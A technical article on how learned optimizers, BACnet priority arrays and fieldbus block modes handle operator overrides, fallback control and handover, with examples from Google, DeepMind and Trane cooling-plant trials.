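*Block Modes*, from the manual for a GE fieldbus device, describes how connected function blocks detect a change in a signal's status and change their own modes in response. This is standard behaviour for function blocks, but an outside program has to meet the same requirements without having it built in. If the engineers connect a learned optimizer to the setpoint value but not to the status, the optimizer keeps raising the setpoint while the fieldbus sends "Not Invited" for two hours.

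### Planning with one loop missing

Losing one loop also makes the optimizer's commands to other loops wrong. Suppose a heater has two burner zones, north and south, each with its own fuel loop and its own stream of oil. Raising a zone's fuel setpoint by one unit warms the oil in that zone by 1 °C and the oil in the other zone by 0.5 °C. If $u$ stands for the changes in fuel setpoint and $y$ for the resulting changes in temperature, then

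$$\begin{pmatrix} y_N \\ y_S \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u_N \\ u_S \end{pmatrix}$$

The optimizer calculates that the north oil should be 1.5 °C warmer and the south oil should stay as it is. It raises north by 2 and lowers south by 1, which gives $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ in the north and $1 - 1 = 0$ in the south.

If the north loop is in manual, only the south move takes effect. The north oil cools by 0.5 °C and the south oil by 1 °C. The squared errors sum to $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$, compared with $1.5^2 = 2.25$ if the optimizer had done nothing.

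The next cycle doesn't correct the errors. The optimizer now reads temperatures that are 2 °C too low in the north and 1 °C too low in the south. Because its model assumes that both loops work, the exact solution is to raise the north setpoint by 2 units and leave the south setpoint alone. The north loop is in manual, so neither temperature changes, and five minutes later the calculation gives the same answer. The north setpoint climbs by 2 units per cycle, the same runaway as in the maintenance example, but caused here by ordinary feedback. Meanwhile the south oil stays 1 °C too cold, although its own loop works and could warm it.

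An optimizer that knows the north loop is unavailable looks for the best move with south alone. It minimizes

$$(0.5\,u_S - 1.5)^2 + (u_S - 0)^2$$

The minimum is at $u_S = 0.6$, which warms the north oil by 0.3 °C and the south oil by 0.6 °C, for a score of 1.8. This is only modestly better than doing nothing, because one loop can't meet two targets. The best available plan now raises south by 0.6, whereas the original plan lowered it by 1.

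The best move also depends on how much each error matters. If an error in the south oil counts ten times as much, it shrinks to about 0.07. Plant staff have to decide how to weight the errors in advance, since an operator who puts one loop in manual may not expect the optimizer to accept a larger temperature error in the other.

Conventional MPC makes this adjustment as part of its normal operation. On each cycle it checks which loops it may move. It drops an unavailable loop from the list of moves to calculate but keeps it in the model as a measured disturbance, so that the program still takes account of what the operator does with it. If the operator changes the north fuel by $d$ units by hand, the best south move becomes

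$$u_S = 0.6 - 0.8\,d$$

This gives the 0.6 above when the operator leaves north alone, and −1, the original plan, when the operator happens to raise north by 2. When there are more targets than working loops, the program can also drop the less important targets first.

### What a learned optimizer needs in its inputs

How easily a learned optimizer can do the same depends on which part of it is learned. If the learned part is the plant model, a separate search can choose the setpoints, holding the north loop at its present value and varying only the others, as MPC does. The model still needs the loop's mode as an input, because in manual the valve no longer compensates for colder oil. A model trained only on automatic operation would predict the wrong temperature.

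If the learned part is the rule for choosing setpoints, there is no separate search from which to drop a loop. If the rule's output for the two-zone heater is (+2, −1), and the surrounding software simply blocks the north value, the plant gets (0, −1), the harmful combination. The rule has to have learned to calculate a different south move when north is missing, and for that it needs at least these inputs:

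- the actual mode of each loop, or a flag showing whether the optimizer may move it;
- the setpoint or valve position that the loop is really using, in place of the optimizer's last command;
- the status of each measurement, so that a frozen 350.0 doesn't count as a reading.

The inputs help only if the training data include cases where loops are unavailable. Otherwise the flag never changes during training, and the program cannot learn what to do when it does.

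*Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (2026) examines such a case. Its learned controller manages simulated carbon dioxide storage through 11 control channels, and an injector's channel becomes unavailable. The controller still outputs 11 numbers, but a mask replaces the lost channel's number with its lowest permitted value. During retraining, the researchers apply the same mask when they collect new data, update the learned model of the storage site, and generate practice runs with that model, so the controller never practises with a channel it will not have in use. They also apply the mask when they evaluate the result.

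A loop in manual differs from the failed injector in two ways. The operator may leave the valve at 42 percent and move it to 55 an hour later, so the mask has to carry the loop's real value. The loop may also be in manual for only 20 minutes, which is too short for retraining, so the optimizer has to be trained with missing loops beforehand. Eleven channels allow 11 ways to lose one and 55 ways to lose two, which is easy to cover in simulation. With 60 loops there are 1,770 pairs alone, so the trainers would have to sample combinations at random, and might do better to focus on those that operators use. For combinations not covered in training, the cautious choice is to stop the optimizer's writes to all the loops that strongly affect one another.

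### When the optimizer stops writing

The opposite failure occurs when the loop is in remote cascade and the computer sending its setpoints crashes. Fieldbus blocks handle this with mode shedding. If no new remote value arrives before a timer expires, or one arrives with a bad status, the block switches to a mode that doesn't depend on the outside computer. *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, another thread on the Emerson forum, recommends the feature for plants that receive setpoints from third-party predictive or adaptive control software.

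The timer setting has to suit the optimizer's cycle. Endress+Hauser's example uses 200 milliseconds, and with a five-minute optimizer the loop would drop out of remote cascade that soon after every write. A fifteen-minute timer would tolerate two missed writes but could leave the heater on an old setpoint for up to fifteen minutes after the optimizer crashes. Setting the timer to zero disables shedding, so the last value stays in force indefinitely while the faceplate still shows remote cascade. An optimizer that skips a write when its target has barely changed can also trip the timer, so it should repeat its value on every cycle.

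A timer can't detect an optimizer that keeps writing nonsensical values on schedule. If the optimizer checks its own inputs and outputs, it can send its value with a bad status when a check fails, which makes the block shed at once.

The engineers choose where the block goes:

| Destination | Effect on the heater |
|---|---|
| Next permitted mode | Cascade if a controller in the plant can supply the setpoint, otherwise usually automatic |
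| Automatic | The loop holds a local setpoint, which the operator can change |
| Manual | The valve stays where it is until the operator moves it |
| Retained target | The loop goes back to the mode requested before remote cascade |

For the heater, automatic is generally the best choice. The temperature sensor and the PID formula still work when the optimizer's computer has failed, whereas in manual the outlet temperature would drift with every change in the oil. Engineers also need to know which setpoint the loop will use. In Endress+Hauser's example, they enter a safe operating value that the loop uses if the remote value times out. If that value is 340 and the optimizer was holding 356, a network fault would lower the heater's setpoint by 16 degrees.

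Each destination can be set to "normal return" or "no return", making eight options. With normal return, the block goes back to remote cascade automatically once the computer is running and has completed the handshake. With no return, it stays where it is until somebody requests remote cascade again. The choice determines whether the optimizer can undo what an operator did during the outage.

Suppose the optimizer's computer fails and the heater drops to automatic at 350 °C. At 10:02 the operator sees the hot spot on the tube and enters 342. The computer restarts at 10:40. With normal return, the handshake starts the optimizer at 342, so the setpoint doesn't jump. It then climbs 1 °C per cycle and reaches 350 at 11:20, which undoes the operator's change even though the operator never gave the loop back. With no return, the setpoint stays at 342.

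Automatic return has a good case too. A switch in the control network might fail for 20 minutes at three in the morning and make 60 loops shed at once. If nobody touched any of them, there is no human decision to protect, and 60 confirmations at a minute each would occupy the operator for an hour. The operator would probably miss some loops, and the optimizer would run for days with part of its equipment unavailable. But with automatic return, a connection that repeatedly fails and recovers would pass the loops back and forth all night, and after an outage of several hours the plant may be in a different state from the one the optimizer last handled.

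A sensible rule would return the loop automatically after a short outage in which no operator changed it, and ask for confirmation otherwise. None of the eight options depends on the length of the outage or on an operator's entry, so engineers have to add this logic. One way is to select normal return and have the DCS change the loop's target mode to automatic as soon as an operator enters a setpoint or moves the valve, which cancels the automatic return for that loop only. The parameter starts at an invalid value, so somebody has to choose an option for every loop. Endress+Hauser's worked example for remote cascade uses "Shed to Auto, Normal return", and an engineer who copies it gets automatic return even if nobody at the plant has discussed it.

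The shed options apply only when the computer fails. An operator who puts the loop in manual changes its target mode, and the loop stays in manual until somebody changes the target again. That second change serves as the confirmation, as long as the optimizer has no permission to write target modes.

Handing back one loop can also move others. In the two-zone heater, the optimizer had raised the south fuel by 0.6 while north was in manual. When the operator hands north back to the optimizer, the best plan is again +2 for north and −1 for south, so the south setpoint falls by 1.6 units although nobody has touched its faceplate. The operator should be able to see the planned moves for both zones before confirming, and the optimizer should spread them over several cycles.

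## Sixteen priority levels in building automation

In a fieldbus loop, the mode determines which party's setpoint the controller uses. BACnet, a communication standard for building automation, instead keeps all parties' values and ranks them. The US engineering society ASHRAE maintains the standard, which lets a chiller, a room controller and an energy program from different makers exchange data. According to *Changing the BACnet Present Value*, by Chipkin, a company that sells BACnet tools, any device on a BACnet network can write to any other device's writable data. The standard therefore has to handle conflicting commands.

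BACnet represents each data point, such as the temperature setpoint for a building's chilled water, as an object. The object's Present_Value is the number in force. If that number is "commandable", the object also has a Priority_Array, a table of 16 slots in which slot 1 has the highest priority and slot 16 the lowest. ASHRAE (2025) quotes the rules in an official interpretation of the standard:

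- A party writes a value with a priority from 1 to 16, and the value goes into that slot.
- An empty slot contains a special value, Null. The device uses the value in the highest-priority slot that is not Null.
- A party releases its slot by writing Null with the same priority.
- A write that states no priority goes into slot 16.

If all the slots are empty, the device uses a number stored in a separate property, Relinquish_Default, as Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, from a maker of industrial controllers, explains. With $v_i$ for the value in slot $i$ and $v_{\text{default}}$ for the stored number, the setpoint in force is

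$$s = \begin{cases} v_k, \quad k = \min\{\,i : v_i \neq \text{Null}\,\} & \text{if any slot has a value} \\ v_{\text{default}} & \text{if all 16 are Null} \end{cases}$$

Beckhoff lists the levels that have a named purpose:

| Level | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety |
| 2 | Automatic life safety |
| 5 | Critical equipment control, such as defrosting |
| 6 | Minimum on and off times for equipment |
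| 8 | Manual operator |
| 16 | Default for writes with no stated priority |

Each site can assign the other levels, and Chipkin notes that even the named purposes are only suggestions. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022), for example, assigns level 15 to time schedules. On such a system, level 14 suits an optimizer because it ranks above the schedule and below the operator.

### An operator at level 8 and an optimizer at level 14

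Suppose an optimizer holds a hospital's chilled water at 7.5 °C. At 10:02 the operator wants 6.0 °C because an operating room is too humid and colder water removes more moisture from the air. The fallback controller, the rule-based program that ran the plant before the optimizer, still writes its own setpoint at level 16.

| Time | Event | Slot 8 | Slot 14 | Slot 16 | In force (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
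| 09:55 | Optimizer writes 7.5 | Null | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 10:02 | Operator enters 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 10:05 | Optimizer writes 7.5 again | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 13:00 | Operator releases slot 8 | Null | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 14:02 | Optimizer crashes | Null | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 15:30 | Fallback controller writes 6.5 | Null | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 16:10 | Engineer releases slot 14 | Null | Null | 6.5 | 6.5 |

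The 10:05 write does not affect the chiller, because the priority slots serve the same purpose as separate fields and a hold flag would on the heater.

The release at 13:00 takes effect at once, so the setpoint would jump if the optimizer had moved its target in the meantime. To avoid this, the optimizer can read slot 8 on each cycle and, while it contains a value, copy that value into slot 14. The release then leaves the setpoint at 6.0, and the optimizer moves away from it in small steps. However, slot 14 no longer shows the operator the optimizer's target.

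An operator can also hand the setpoint back incorrectly by typing 7.5 instead of releasing the slot. The screen looks normal because it shows the optimizer's number. But slot 8 still contains 7.5, so when the optimizer writes 8.0 at 13:05, the setpoint stays at 7.5, possibly for months.

After the crash, slot 14 still contains 7.5. The fallback controller correctly requests 6.5 on a hot afternoon, but it writes to a lower-priority slot, so the chiller never uses the value. The slots have no counterpart to the fieldbus timer that moves a loop out of remote cascade when the computer stops communicating, so engineers have to add one. Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*, describe how 12 software providers did this kind of work in 44 buildings, with software that usually wrote its setpoints every five minutes. They recommend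 that the software also send a heartbeat, a signal that shows the connection is working, and that the building's own control sequences take over when the heartbeat stops. On this chiller, the BMS would have to write Null at level 14 whenever it missed a few heartbeats.

### The optimizer in the operator's slot

The example depends on the optimizer writing at level 14. If someone configured it to write at level 8 instead, it would share a slot with the operator. Chipkin explains that when two devices command the same slot, the later value replaces the earlier one. If the operator entered 6.0 at 10:02 and the optimizer wrote 7.5 at 10:05, the 6.0 would be lost, as it was on the heater.

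Sharing a slot also lets the optimizer release an operator's command. If the optimizer writes Null at level 8 when it shuts down for an update, it deletes whatever is in the slot, including an operator's 6.0. The chiller then falls back to 7.0 from slot 16, a value that neither the operator nor the optimizer set. Anyone who checks the array for human overrides will also find what looks like one on every point the optimizer controls.

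An optimizer that writes at a higher priority than level 8 causes a different problem. If it has written 7.5 to slot 5, the operator's 6.0 goes into slot 8 and stays there without effect. If an engineer releases slot 5 three weeks later, the chiller's setpoint suddenly drops to 6.0.

Such mistakes are easy to make because somebody has to choose the level for each point. In *From fault-detection to automated fault correction*, Pritoni, Lin and colleagues (2022) connected fault-correction software to four buildings. One of their partners used software in which engineers had to configure a BACnet priority for every setpoint or command it would write.

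A gateway can choose a write's priority without anyone noticing. Programs that use OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial software and equipment, reach BACnet devices through a gateway that translates between the two and needs a priority for each write it passes on. OPC Foundation's *Write with priority*, part of the official specification for this translation, calls for a configurable default that "should be the BACnet priority 8", the manual operator's level. A write with no stated priority therefore goes into slot 16 when a program sends it over BACnet directly, but into slot 8 when it goes through a gateway with the recommended default.

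Level 8 suits an operator's screen behind the gateway, since the operator expects an entry to take effect. The specification leaves the setting open, so an engineer can change it to 14. But if the operator's screen and the optimizer use the same gateway, no single default suits both. WinCC OA's *Command Priorization* describes a similar arrangement in supervisory software, where the engineer sets the command priority for each BACnet device. Unless the gateway or driver can give each program its own level, the optimizer needs a separate connection.

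### Setpoints without slots

Many BACnet properties have no Priority_Array. According to ASHRAE's text, a device ignores the priority in a write to such a property, and Chipkin explains that the last write wins. The operator's 6.0 at level 8 and the optimizer's 7.5 at level 14 go into the same field, and the optimizer's next cycle overwrites the 6.0.

The standard requires priority slots on output objects, which drive physical equipment such as valves. A setpoint is a number usually stored in a value object, where the manufacturer chooses whether to include priority slots. Two chillers in the same basement could therefore handle setpoint commands differently.

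Writing Null to release a setpoint without slots has no effect either. The standard requires the device to leave the number unchanged and report success. ASHRAE introduced this rule to prevent pointless error messages, and it also means programs don't have to check what kind of object they are writing to. But when an optimizer shuts down and tries to release its 7.5 this way, it receives a confirmation even though the 7.5 stays in force.

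Chipkin suggests looking for the Priority_Array and Relinquish_Default properties on the object, but warns that their presence isn't a guarantee. A test during commissioning gives a better answer:

1. Write 7.5 at level 14.
2. Write 6.0 at level 8.
3. Write 7.5 at level 14 again, and read the setpoint. A device with working slots returns 6.0, and one without returns 7.5.
4. Write Null at level 8 and read again. A device with working slots now returns 7.5.

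The test should run on every model of controller, because some devices do neither. Granderson and colleagues report an older controller that accepted none of the software's commands. They suspect someone had disabled writes at lower priorities to protect its memory chip, which can be erased only a limited number of times. The concern is reasonable, because an optimizer that runs every five minutes writes to each setpoint about 105,000 times a year.

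Where a setpoint has no priority slots, engineers can create a new commandable point in the BMS and program the controller to copy that point's value into the real setpoint. The operator's screen and the optimizer then both write to the new point. If that isn't possible, the optimizer has to compare the setpoint with the last value it wrote before writing again, though this method has gaps.

### Overrides that nobody releases

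Because the slots protect an operator's value, it can remain long after anyone needs it. In *Can We Fix It Automatically?*, Lin, Pritoni and colleagues (2020) from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory define this as a fault in which an operator means to override a setpoint or command briefly but neglects to release it. One of the three software providers they worked with chose to build a correction for it because widespread and improper use of manual overrides was "a very common issue" among its clients.

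A stale override usually triggers no alarm. If the hospital's humidity problem lasts two hours and the 6.0 stays in slot 8 for a month, the rooms remain comfortable. Suppose the chiller draws 400 kW and uses 3 percent more electricity for each degree of colder water. The extra 1.5 degrees then adds 18 kW to the load, or about 13,000 kWh over 30 days, which is easy to miss in a hospital's electricity bill.

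There is little evidence on how common such overrides are, and the most striking claims come from companies that sell remedies. KODE Labs, a building software company, reports that its product commonly finds hundreds or thousands of active overrides across large retail portfolios, many lasting weeks or months and some with no recorded reason. The company doesn't say how many setpoints the portfolios contain, so the counts can't be converted to a rate.

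Large independent studies of faults have not settled the question. Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*, analyzed fault reports from over 60,000 pieces of heating, cooling and ventilation equipment. On an average day, 40 percent of the air-handling units had at least one reported fault, but the written results give no rate for manual overrides. Katipamula and Fernandez (2020), in *Improving Commercial Building Operations through Building Re-tuning*, list removing manual overrides among 147 measures from a study of 151 buildings. The median energy saving of 12 percent is for all the measures together.

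The only direct figures on how overrides affect energy use come from Utilivisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency*, which describes a power outage that reset a campus cooling system the company had helped optimize and cleared years of forgotten overrides. This fits Chipkin's account, in which a device sets every slot to Null when it restarts. After adjustment for the weather, the load on the chillers fell by 6 percent and energy consumption fell by 8 to 25 percent, depending on the building. These figures are a vendor's report on one site, and an outage resets other things besides overrides, so they suggest that overrides can greatly increase energy use but are not a good estimate for other buildings. The outage would also have cleared any overrides that operators still needed.

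### Expiry times

The simplest remedy is a hold that expires automatically. Fowler (2014), writing for a firm that checks how well building systems work, proposes a physical button that overrides the automatic control for a set time, such as 24 hours, which operators can adjust within limits. He also wants alerts for systems that are not in automatic, and stresses that owners should not prevent operators from overriding. A value stays in its slot until something writes Null, so the BMS needs a program that writes Null to slot 8 when the time is up.

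The right length depends on how long the operator needs the value. If the need lasts $L$ hours, the hold expires after $H$ hours, and the operator renews it immediately each time, the number of renewals is $\lceil L/H \rceil - 1$ and the hold outlasts the need by $H\lceil L/H \rceil - L$ hours. (The brackets mean rounding up.)

| Expiry | Two-hour humidity problem | Three-day repair |
|---|---|---|
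| 30 minutes | 3 renewals, no excess | 143 renewals, no excess |
| 24 hours | No renewals, 22 hours too long | 2 renewals, no excess |
| None | Stays until someone releases it | Stays until someone releases it |

Operators don't always renew a hold immediately, so contention returns. Suppose the hold lasts 30 minutes and the operator takes 10 minutes to notice that it has ended. In each 40-minute period the chiller runs at 6.0 °C for 30 minutes and at 7.5 °C for 10, so the average setpoint is about 6.4 °C, and the operator has to enter 6.0 twelve times in an eight-hour shift. The heater setpoint was overwritten in the same way, but every five minutes instead of every 40. The operator may eventually get around the timer, for example by switching the chiller to local control at its own panel, which prevents the optimizer and the rest of the BMS from adjusting it.

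Software that cleans up overrides can cause the same problem. Granderson and colleagues describe programs that read the priority array, find overrides older than a chosen threshold, and offer to release them. In one field test, a unit was already failing to cool its air enough with its chilled-water valve fully open when, shortly after 2 pm, someone fixed the valve partly open. By about 9 the next morning, the software had diagnosed the fault, an operator had authorized the release, and the valve was fully open again. Granderson and colleagues recommend that staff have the final say on each release, which matters because the age of an override doesn't show whether somebody still needs it.

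The same paper describes programs that correct room setpoints that fall outside a site's policy. One program checked 250 air terminal units and found 30 cases outside the limits. A 70 °F setpoint where the policy minimum is 72 °F may be a mistake, or an engineer may have lowered it for a room full of equipment. Most providers make the correction once, when they detect a deviation. One provider applied it continuously in many buildings, so an engineer with a good reason for 70 °F would need an exemption from the policy as well as a new setpoint.

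The BMS can avoid much of the trouble by warning the operator half an hour before the 24 hours are up and asking whether to extend or release the hold. If nobody answers, it could release a hold on a comfort setpoint, but it should keep one that protects damaged equipment.

### Reviews and records

Holds without a timer need a regular review. At a shift change, the outgoing and incoming operators can go through the filled slots at level 8 together and release those that no longer have a purpose. This catches the retyped 7.5, which looks normal on the setpoint's own screen. Reviewing every hold works for a dozen but not for the thousands that KODE Labs describes, where operators would have to start with new holds and those past a certain age. An office building with one daytime engineer has no shift change, so it would need a weekly review instead.

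Both methods depend on knowing who wrote each value and when. In 2008 a reader asked Chipkin whether a device records the source of a command, and the company replied that the standard didn't require it and that it had never seen a device that recorded it. ASHRAE has since added properties for this. Value_Source_Array holds the source of the last command at each priority, according to Elipse's documentation for its supervisory software (*timeValue.valueSourceArray*). Command_Time_Array holds the time of each, according to a 2020 ASHRAE correction to the standard.

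Another property, Last_Command_Time, is easier to misread. Suppose the optimizer makes its last write at 11:00 and crashes while the operator's 6.0 is in force. At 15:00 the operator releases slot 8, and the chiller goes to 7.5. Last_Command_Time now shows 15:00, because after a release ASHRAE defines it as the time of the release, not the time when the value now in force was written. An operator could conclude that the optimizer had just written 7.5, when it had stopped four hours earlier. The entry for slot 14 in Command_Time_Array shows 11:00. A BMS could also use that entry as a heartbeat, provided the device updates it even when the optimizer writes the same number again.

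ASHRAE allows the two time properties only on objects with a Priority_Array, so a setpoint without slots lacks them as well. The recorded source may be only a reference to a device and an object, which distinguishes the optimizer's server from the operators' workstation but doesn't identify the operator. An addendum that ASHRAE approved in September 2024 covers authentication and authorization, which could eventually let a controller reject an optimizer's write at level 8. The BMS has to prompt for the operator's name and the reason for the hold when the operator enters the value.

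## Google and DeepMind's cooling controllers

The learned optimizers that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built for cooling plants rely less on resolving conflicts one setpoint at a time, as BACnet does, and more on a switch that gives control of the whole plant to either the optimizer or the fallback controller. Google began using one in its own data centres, and DeepMind and Google later tested a related system in two commercial facilities with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems.

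### From recommendations to direct control

Data centres use chillers, pumps and cooling towers to remove heat from their servers. Google (2016) announced that DeepMind's machine learning had cut the energy Google used for cooling by up to 40 percent. DeepMind had trained groups of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group predicted power usage effectiveness, the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Two others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the team could check whether a recommended action would keep the plant within its limits.

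Operators reviewed this advisory system's recommendations and carried them out themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators' feedback led to the push for direct control. The operators had learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. If it takes a minute to review and enter one set of values, an operator following a five-minute cycle spends a fifth of the shift doing so. Gamble and Gao helped develop the system, so their account may not represent every operator's view.

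In the 2018 system, cloud software collects data from the plant every five minutes and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect its energy use. It picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that meets its safety constraints and sends it to the data centre, where the local control system checks the values before carrying them out. Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling was 12 percent lower than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 percent lower nine months later. They had kept the optimizer within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

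Google's 30 percent figure compares the plant with its own past, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of it. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticized the 40 percent claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. In their own study, they used model predictive control at Google's data centres and documented a 17.9 percent cut in cooling costs.

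### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Function |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions in which the software has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again at the site |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety constraints |
| Automatic failover | Moves the system to a neutral state after a violation |
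| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the plant |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when it leaves AI control |
| Human override | Supersedes any action by the AI |

Several of these safeguards only protect the plant from a faulty optimizer. Uncertainty estimation, for example, makes a bad setpoint less likely, but it doesn't help an operator who wants 7 °C when the optimizer has chosen 9 °C with high confidence and both values are safe.

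Human override settles that disagreement in the operator's favor, whether or not the operator is right. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) describes a tornado watch in the US Midwest during which the AI made changes to a Google cooling plant's settings that operators found counterintuitive. Closer scrutiny showed that the new settings saved energy in those conditions. Still, staff preparing for a tornado might reasonably prefer settings they understand to a few hours of energy savings, and the override rule lets them make that choice.

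Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the on-site rules then take over. The smooth transfer matters because the rules may call for a very different arrangement of equipment. Suppose the optimizer is running four cooling towers at half speed, while the rules would run two at full speed. An abrupt switch could stop two towers before the others had sped up, warming the water returning to the chillers. As with bumpless transfer in a single loop, the rules would have to start from the four towers and move to two in steps. Gamble and Gao don't explain how the system smooths the transfer, but operators who trust it have less reason to hesitate before leaving AI control.

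The local control system's second check limits what the cloud software can do even when the software's own checks fail. A check against limits, like Rosenthal's gate on the distillation column, can pass a safe value that reverses an operator's choice. But at Google the operators control the limits. An operator who wants 7 °C could in principle narrow the permitted range to 6.9–7.1 °C, which would work much like a hold. Whether this would work in practice depends on how the local system treats a value outside the range. If it corrects only that value, the optimizer can keep running everything else, but if it rejects the whole set of actions, narrowing one range could block all of them.

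### Holding one setpoint

The public account of Google's system doesn't explain whether an operator can hold one setpoint while the AI controls the rest. "Human override" could mean holding a single pump or taking the whole plant off AI control.

Suppose a cooling plant draws 1,000 kW under the on-site rules and 700 kW under the optimizer, and a repair requires one pump to stay at a fixed speed for three days. If the operator's only choice is to leave AI control, the plant uses an extra 300 × 72 = 21,600 kWh. An operator who knows this may put up with a minor worry about one pump to keep the savings elsewhere. Holding only the pump's speed would use much less extra energy, but the optimizer might then work around the hold by changing the other equipment, as the refinery optimizer did when it raised the heater's feed, which can't happen if the plant leaves AI control.

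Gamble and Gao also don't describe how the plant returns to AI control. Their smooth transfer covers failovers, when the AI gives up control. They don't say who may hand control back, or whether the optimizer then starts from the settings the operator left.

### The trials with Trane

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe BCOOLER, an optimizer with a core algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. They tested it on a university's chiller plant, which cooled several campus buildings, and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At both sites, the fallback controller was Trane's sequence of operations, a set of programmed rules that starts and stops equipment and chooses its setpoints.

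Every five minutes the optimizer sent an action of 12 values. At one facility these included temperature setpoints for three chillers, the flow of condenser water (which carries heat to the cooling towers), and the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps to run. Hand-written rules chose the number of chillers because that decision affects the next two hours, while the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

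The optimizer had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on observations, meaning sensor readings. An action constraint might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42 °F, and the software can check that before sending anything. An observation constraint might require the supply water to stay at or below 45 °F, which also depends on the weather and the building, so the software has to predict whether its action will lead to a violation. On each cycle it worked as follows:

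1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of the 12 values that met all the action constraints.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the constrained sensor readings for each combination.
3. It discarded any combination that seemed likely to violate an observation constraint.
4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks.

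For an upper limit $u$, a combination survived step 3 if

$$\mu + \alpha\,\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their spread (the standard deviation), and $\alpha$ was 1. With a limit of 45 °F and an average prediction of 44.6, a combination passes if the spread is 0.3 and fails if it is 0.5.

In about 5 percent of cycles, or about 14 a day, the optimizer instead favoured combinations that looked promising but uncertain, because trying them produced useful training data. These experiments still had to pass both sets of constraints, but an operator might reasonably wonder why the optimizer had chosen them.

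The trials also required changes to the BMS, including a new switch that let it follow either the sequence of operations or the optimizer's values. The BMS ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment. If the optimizer sent 40 °F and the BMS had a minimum of 42 °F, for example, the chiller could receive 42 °F. Luo and colleagues treat these alterations as part of the plant's response to an action, which affects what the optimizer learns from its records.

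Putting the switch in the BMS also helps with the race between check and write. The optimizer had up to a minute of each five-minute cycle to calculate an action, and if the operator turned off AI control in the BMS during that minute, the late action would have no effect.

### How the optimizer lost control and got it back

By default, the sequence of operations ran the facility. The optimizer could send its values, but the BMS accepted them only after its operator had switched on AI control. Luo and colleagues describe the optimizer as having been "kicked out" when it lost control afterwards, which could happen in three ways:

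| Reason | How AI control ended |
|---|---|
| The optimizer violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount | Automatically |
| It produced no action, because of a software bug or conflicting constraints | Automatically |
| The developers or the BMS provider were uncomfortable with its recommendations | Either party switched it off |

In all three cases, the sequence of operations took over the whole plant. After a manual exit, Trane had to flip the switch again before the optimizer could resume. Luo and colleagues state this requirement only for manual exits, so it is unclear whether the optimizer could resume by itself after an automatic exit. Fieldbus engineers face the same choice between normal return and no return.

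It is unclear whether the facility's own staff could switch off AI control directly. Luo and colleagues name themselves and the BMS provider, Trane, as able to end it, and describe facility managers mainly as a source of constraints. A manager could presumably call Trane, but that would take longer than switching the AI off from the control room.

A setpoint that looks wrong to an operator may be correct. In one case, a chiller's own temperature sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The optimizer had learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F water in the main pipe. An operator who lowered the setpoint to 45 °F would have got 43 °F water and wasted energy. But if a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same 47 °F setpoint would produce water 2 °F above the limit. The optimizer trained on new data every day,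 so it might need some time to adapt. Until it did, the technician would know about the recalibration, but the optimizer's model wouldn't reflect it.

### Cycles with no permitted action

In some cycles, the constraints left the optimizer with nothing it was allowed to do. The following example uses invented numbers but includes a real rule from the trials, that chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours:

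- A second chiller started at 13:30, so it has to run until 15:30.
- Each running chiller needs at least 1,200 gallons of condenser water a minute, or 2,400 for two.
- At 14:00 the facility manager limits the plant to one condenser pump, which can deliver at most 1,800 gallons a minute.

Each of the three rules is reasonable, and any two can be satisfied together, but all three leave no permitted action until 15:30. The optimizer therefore returns control to the sequence of operations. Someone in the control room might see this as an AI failure, although the cause is the pump limit entered at 14:00.

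Luo and colleagues found conflicts like this when they investigated cycles with no output, and worked with Trane to fix them. Such conflicts are hard to prevent because facility managers, who can easily judge whether a particular situation is acceptable, had never had to write down every limit in a form software could use. Some limits also depended on values the managers chose, so changing one number could create a conflict with a rule written months earlier.

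The team also regularly compared the optimizer's decisions with those of the sequence of operations, the plant's older control rules. Several times, the rules had taken an action that the optimizer would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it, so Trane and the researchers relaxed the constraints. Returning control to the older rules could therefore free a plant from some of the optimizer's limits. That is fine if the limits are too strict, as they were in these cases, but any limit a plant really needs should also apply to the fallback controller.

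A similar conflict could arise when an operator hands the plant back to the optimizer, which searched for new values within a maximum step of the previous ones. Suppose the fallback controller leaves the condenser water setpoint at 78 °F, the optimizer may use values only up to 70 °F, and its largest step is 5 °F. The optimizer could get no lower than 73 °F, so it would have no permitted action on its first cycle and would immediately lose control again. To avoid this, the software could allow any move toward the permitted range, or the fallback controller could bring the setpoint into range before the switch.

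### Alternating days and the energy savings

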